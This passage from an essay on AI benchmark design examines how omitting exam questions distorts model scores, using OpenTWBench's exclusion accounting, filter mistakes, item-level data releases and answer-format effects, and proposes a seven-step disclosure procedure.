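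Adding exams does not correct a bias that all of them share. Ten competitions that forbid calculators would all use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and ten that ask only for final answers would never test proofs. In 2025, GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on the four competitions with numerical answers but only 38% on the six proof problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Grok 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 11 points on the numerical competitions, but scored 5 out of 42 at the IMO while Gemini scored 13.3. Balunovic and colleagues advise caution about rankings based on so few problems, but the drop in scores is too large to be luck, and adding a fifth competition with numerical answers would not have revealed it.

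The best models have since closed this gap. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs. A benchmark builder in 2025 could not have known when that would happen, and would have had to include at least one proof competition to find out.

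## The case for allowing omissions that anyone can check

Leaving questions out of a benchmark misleads people mainly when they cannot see what is missing. If a builder publishes which 20 of an exam's 100 questions were left out, anyone can run two models on those 20 and check whether the omission changed which model scores higher. On this view, disclosure can provide most of the benefit of full inclusion, while builders stay free to drop faulty questions or test on a subset that costs less to run. Several groups recommend parts of this approach, but none offers it as an alternative to full inclusion, so the argument is again a reconstruction.

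### What OpenTWBench removed

OpenTWBench, which Huang and colleagues built from Taiwan's national exams, is a good test of the idea because its published counts account for the whole drop from 629,343 extracted items to 253,674 scored ones. The table regroups the reasons for the omissions by their effect on the benchmark.

| Effect of the removal | Items | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Removes repeats | 265,736 | Reprints of an earlier year's question |
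| Leaves questions to another benchmark | 2,948 | Already in TMMLU+ |
| Removes defects | 7,138 | 5,430 officially voided, 1,708 with other faults |
| Changes what the benchmark tests | 99,847 | 70,386 in English, 18,292 in other answer formats, 8,293 that need a figure or other missing material, 2,876 that continue a previous question |

Removing reprints changes only the weights, since a question that examiners used five times now counts once. The 99,847 items in the last row matter much more, though how much depends on what a reader wants to know.

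Qwen3.8-27B, the only model that Huang and colleagues ran on all 253,674 items, scored 82.2%. A reader interested in knowledge of Taiwan, tested in Chinese, can reasonably ignore the removed English questions and unusual formats, but not the 8,293 removed items with missing figures. Adding those back would put the score between 79.6%, if the model got them all wrong, and 82.8%, if it got them all right. A reader interested in the exams as candidates sit them has to add back all 99,847 removed items, which widens the range to 59.0–87.2%. Readers could not have calculated the first range if the paper had given only a total for all removals.

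The accounting also starts too late to include the 2,002 exam papers that the software parsed incompletely. If those papers were as long as the others, they contained about 108,000 questions, roughly as many as the accounting lists as removed for reasons other than being reprints. Many of the 108,000 would have been reprints too. According to OpenTWBench's dataset page, the builders also excluded law questions that another Taiwanese benchmark had already published, but the accounting has no separate row for these.

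A list of removed items can reveal mistakes that a count would hide. Huang and colleagues removed 27 items because the official answers seemed to differ between years, and published details of all 27. Only two are real contradictions. Nine have the same answer every year except for spacing or punctuation, so the stated reason for removing them was wrong. Most of the others depend on a figure that changed from one year to the next.

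### Checking a filter in both directions

Huang and colleagues' first filter for figures searched only for phrases that point to a picture. They avoided searching for the Chinese character for "picture" because that would also have deleted questions about classifying library books, since the Chinese term for this contains the same character. Two early versions of their filter for English had already been too broad, deleting 18,634 valid medical questions because the answer options contained English terms.

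A builder can find such mistakes by reading the deleted questions. The narrow figure filter had the opposite problem, which was harder to notice: it missed questions that should have been deleted. One asked for the name of a muscle marked with an asterisk, and others described a waveform or an ultrasound image and asked what it showed. When Huang and colleagues reread all 148 subjects, they withdrew another 2,180 questions. About 86% of these referred to a figure. The rest continued an earlier question or needed a missing table, passage or attachment.

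Dentistry lost 277 items, electronics 166 and diagnostic radiology 142, so three of the 148 subjects accounted for 27% of the withdrawals. The 2,180 withdrawn items were only 0.9% of the published benchmark, too few to change a model's overall score by a full point, but they could have distorted its dentistry score much more.

A builder therefore has to check both the questions a filter removed and the questions it kept. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was similarly one-sided, because it covered only tasks that a model had trouble with. The builder does not have to read every kept question. A random sample of 300 would have had a 92% chance of including at least one of the 2,180 faulty items, which would have been enough to prompt a wider search.

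### A procedure for disclosing omissions

The procedure below combines these lessons with published guidance. No single source sets it out in full.

1. Fix the exclusion rules before running any model, including the rule for failed runs.
2. List every removed item with its reason, starting from the original exam papers.
3. Run the models on the removed items where possible, and report both the full score and the kept score.
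4. Where a model could not attempt some items, report its lowest and highest possible full scores.
5. Compare two models only on items that both attempted.
6. Name any filter models, and give the selection rule and the date.
7. Release every model's answer to every item, with the mark it received.

Government AI evaluators from nine countries and the European Union support the first step. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats the choice of items as part of the test protocol and calls preregistration best practice. To preregister, evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft report, before they start setting up the model.

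The network's guidance also recommends leaving some questions out of the final score. Evaluators often adjust their prompts to improve a model's performance, and the score will be too high if they make those adjustments on the same questions they report. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustments and 20–30% for the final score. On the 30 AIME problems from one year, that would leave six to nine for the final score. A supporter of full inclusion could instead adjust prompts on an earlier year's exam and score all 30 problems.

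Rules fixed in advance still have to allow corrections. Otherwise, Huang and colleagues would have had to keep scoring models on 2,180 questions that nobody could answer properly. They applied the same review to every subject and published a list of the questions they withdrew. Those questions are still in the dataset, so anyone can calculate a score with or without them.

Some software engineering researchers support reporting both scores. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) say that researchers should justify how they sampled a benchmark's problems and, if they used a convenience sample, discuss what it means for their conclusions. Researchers who adapt an existing benchmark should document each change and, where feasible, report results on both versions. The guidelines use "should" for all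 of these and "must" for more general duties, such as explaining why a benchmark suits the study, so a paper could meet the "must" requirements without reporting a full score.

Models should be compared on the same questions even when the benchmark's builder has disclosed everything. To save money, Huang and colleagues tested most models on a sample of at most 150 questions per subject, 22,021 in total. Small subjects count for more in this sample than in the full benchmark, and Qwen3.8-27B does worse in those subjects. It scored 82.2% on the full benchmark, which looks equal to gemma-4-31B's 82.1% on the sample. But they estimate that Qwen3.8-27B would score 80.1% with the sample's mix of subjects, two points behind gemma-4-31B.

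The date of a difficulty filter matters because the filter's effect changes as models improve. Huang and colleagues, who built a benchmark about everyday life in Taiwan, published the names of the seven models they used to filter questions, the selection rule and the date, 24 August 2026. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above the filter models' range of 47–75%, and the best had reached 91.6%. Huang and colleagues also published how difficult each question was for the filter models, so others can choose a different cut-off.

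### Releasing the answers to individual questions

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should normally publish each question, the test conditions, each model's response and its score. They already have this information after a test, so they would not have to run the models again. To show that this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

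With such data, a reader who disagrees with an exclusion rule can apply another and recalculate every score. The paper's analysis of a simple deduction test from bAbI, an older collection of reasoning tasks, shows why the choice of questions might matter even when they all look alike. In one question, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. The analysis grouped together questions that the same models tended to get right, and the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Some models may favour certain animals, so dropping the "wolf" questions could help one model and hurt another.

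Item-level data can also show whether a builder followed the published rules. Under OpenTWBench's stated rule, only answers in a marked box counted. But until 14 October 2026, its leaderboard also counted answers that a program found elsewhere in the text when the box was missing. Correcting this changed 185 of 215 published scores, 49 of them by more than ten points. An outsider with every response and its mark could have found the error, but not from the rule alone.

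Item-level data covers only the items a model answered. Releasing all of GPT-5's answers to the 477 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI used would not show how it performs on the other 23. The builder still has to run the omitted items or report bounds on the full score.

Few evaluators release data on individual examples in a form that others can easily combine. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes such standardised data as rare and introduces a common format for evaluation results, along with a public repository that covers more than 22,000 models. The format makes the file of individual answers optional because many existing results would not meet a stricter standard.

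### Readers who see only the score

Disclosure does not help someone who sees only the headline score. A person who heard only that GPT-5 had narrowly beaten Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified would not have known that the 23 missing tasks could reverse the result, even though OpenAI had listed them all. Including every task protects this person even if they read nothing else.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, tried to make such details easier to notice. The policy specialists they interviewed said people in their field have little time to piece together technical information. The researchers built a website that by default describes each result in plain language, with warnings such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A builder could likewise report a score as "82.2% on 253,674 of 363,607 distinct questions." This would help people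 who visit the page, but others could still repeat the percentage alone.

Current practice falls far short of the seven steps. Reuel and colleagues examined about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For the typical benchmark, they found only 10.7% of the documentation they sought. That figure may be too low, because their database had a matching documentation record for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. None of the 635 linked to a preregistered plan, although the website is new and builders may not have added links yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

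Even when researchers publish their materials, others may be unable to use them. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of software engineering papers in which 18 studies used OpenAI models and supplied materials. Only five of those supplied enough to run, and none of the five could be fully reproduced. Few people seem to attempt independent checks, either, so an omission that anyone can check may still go unchecked. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

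### Public lists and training data

Public item lists carry the same risk as public exams, which is that developers will train on the questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that developers need to know which questions are in benchmarks to filter them out of their training data, but this only works if developers want to do so. The paper also suggests withholding some questions, restricting access to registered researchers or delaying release, but it acknowledges that nobody has established how well these safeguards would work. Baltes and colleagues also recommend withholding some questions, along with adding unique strings of text to the files. If a model reproduces one of those strings, it was probably trained on the benchmark.

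Publishing a list of removed questions adds little risk when the exam is already public, because the builder can identify each one by its paper and question number. Public questions also help outsiders find leaks. Huang and colleagues were able to examine TMMLU+ for this reason, and they found that 136 of its 20,160 test questions also appeared word for word in the parts meant for training, validation or example prompts. If the exam is secret, the builder can still publish the number of questions removed for each reason, along with scores on the full exam and on the kept questions, but most readers would have to trust those figures.

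### Rules that favour one model

A rule fixed in advance can still favour a particular model. In the Iranian exams, a rule against questions with figures would have favoured Claude Sonnet 4.5 over GPT-5. A laboratory that already knows its model is bad with diagrams could announce a text-only benchmark before testing anything. Preregistration would show that the laboratory had not changed the rule after seeing the results, but not that it had chosen the rule for a fair reason. Reporting the full score would reveal the advantage, if the laboratory ran the questions with figures.

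Rules about answer formats can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Huang and colleagues' first prompt used a traditional Chinese ordinal as an example answer, although the options were labelled A to D. Mistral-Large-675B copied the example's style, and the grading program could not read many of its answers. The model came last with 58.2%, but it scored 83.9% and came first after they rewrote the prompt. With the original prompt, Qwen3.8-27B lost only 17 of its 60,389 responses.

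How a benchmark treats unreadable answers can matter just as much. Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a model adapted for Taiwan, put its answer in the required box on only 32.2% of the exam questions and scored 16.5%, because every other response counted as wrong. Leaving out the unboxed responses would have raised its score to about 51%, and having a program search the text for an answer gave 47.9%. The OpenTWBench leaderboard now publishes the share of readable answers beside each score, so readers can see that this model's low score comes largely from its answer format.
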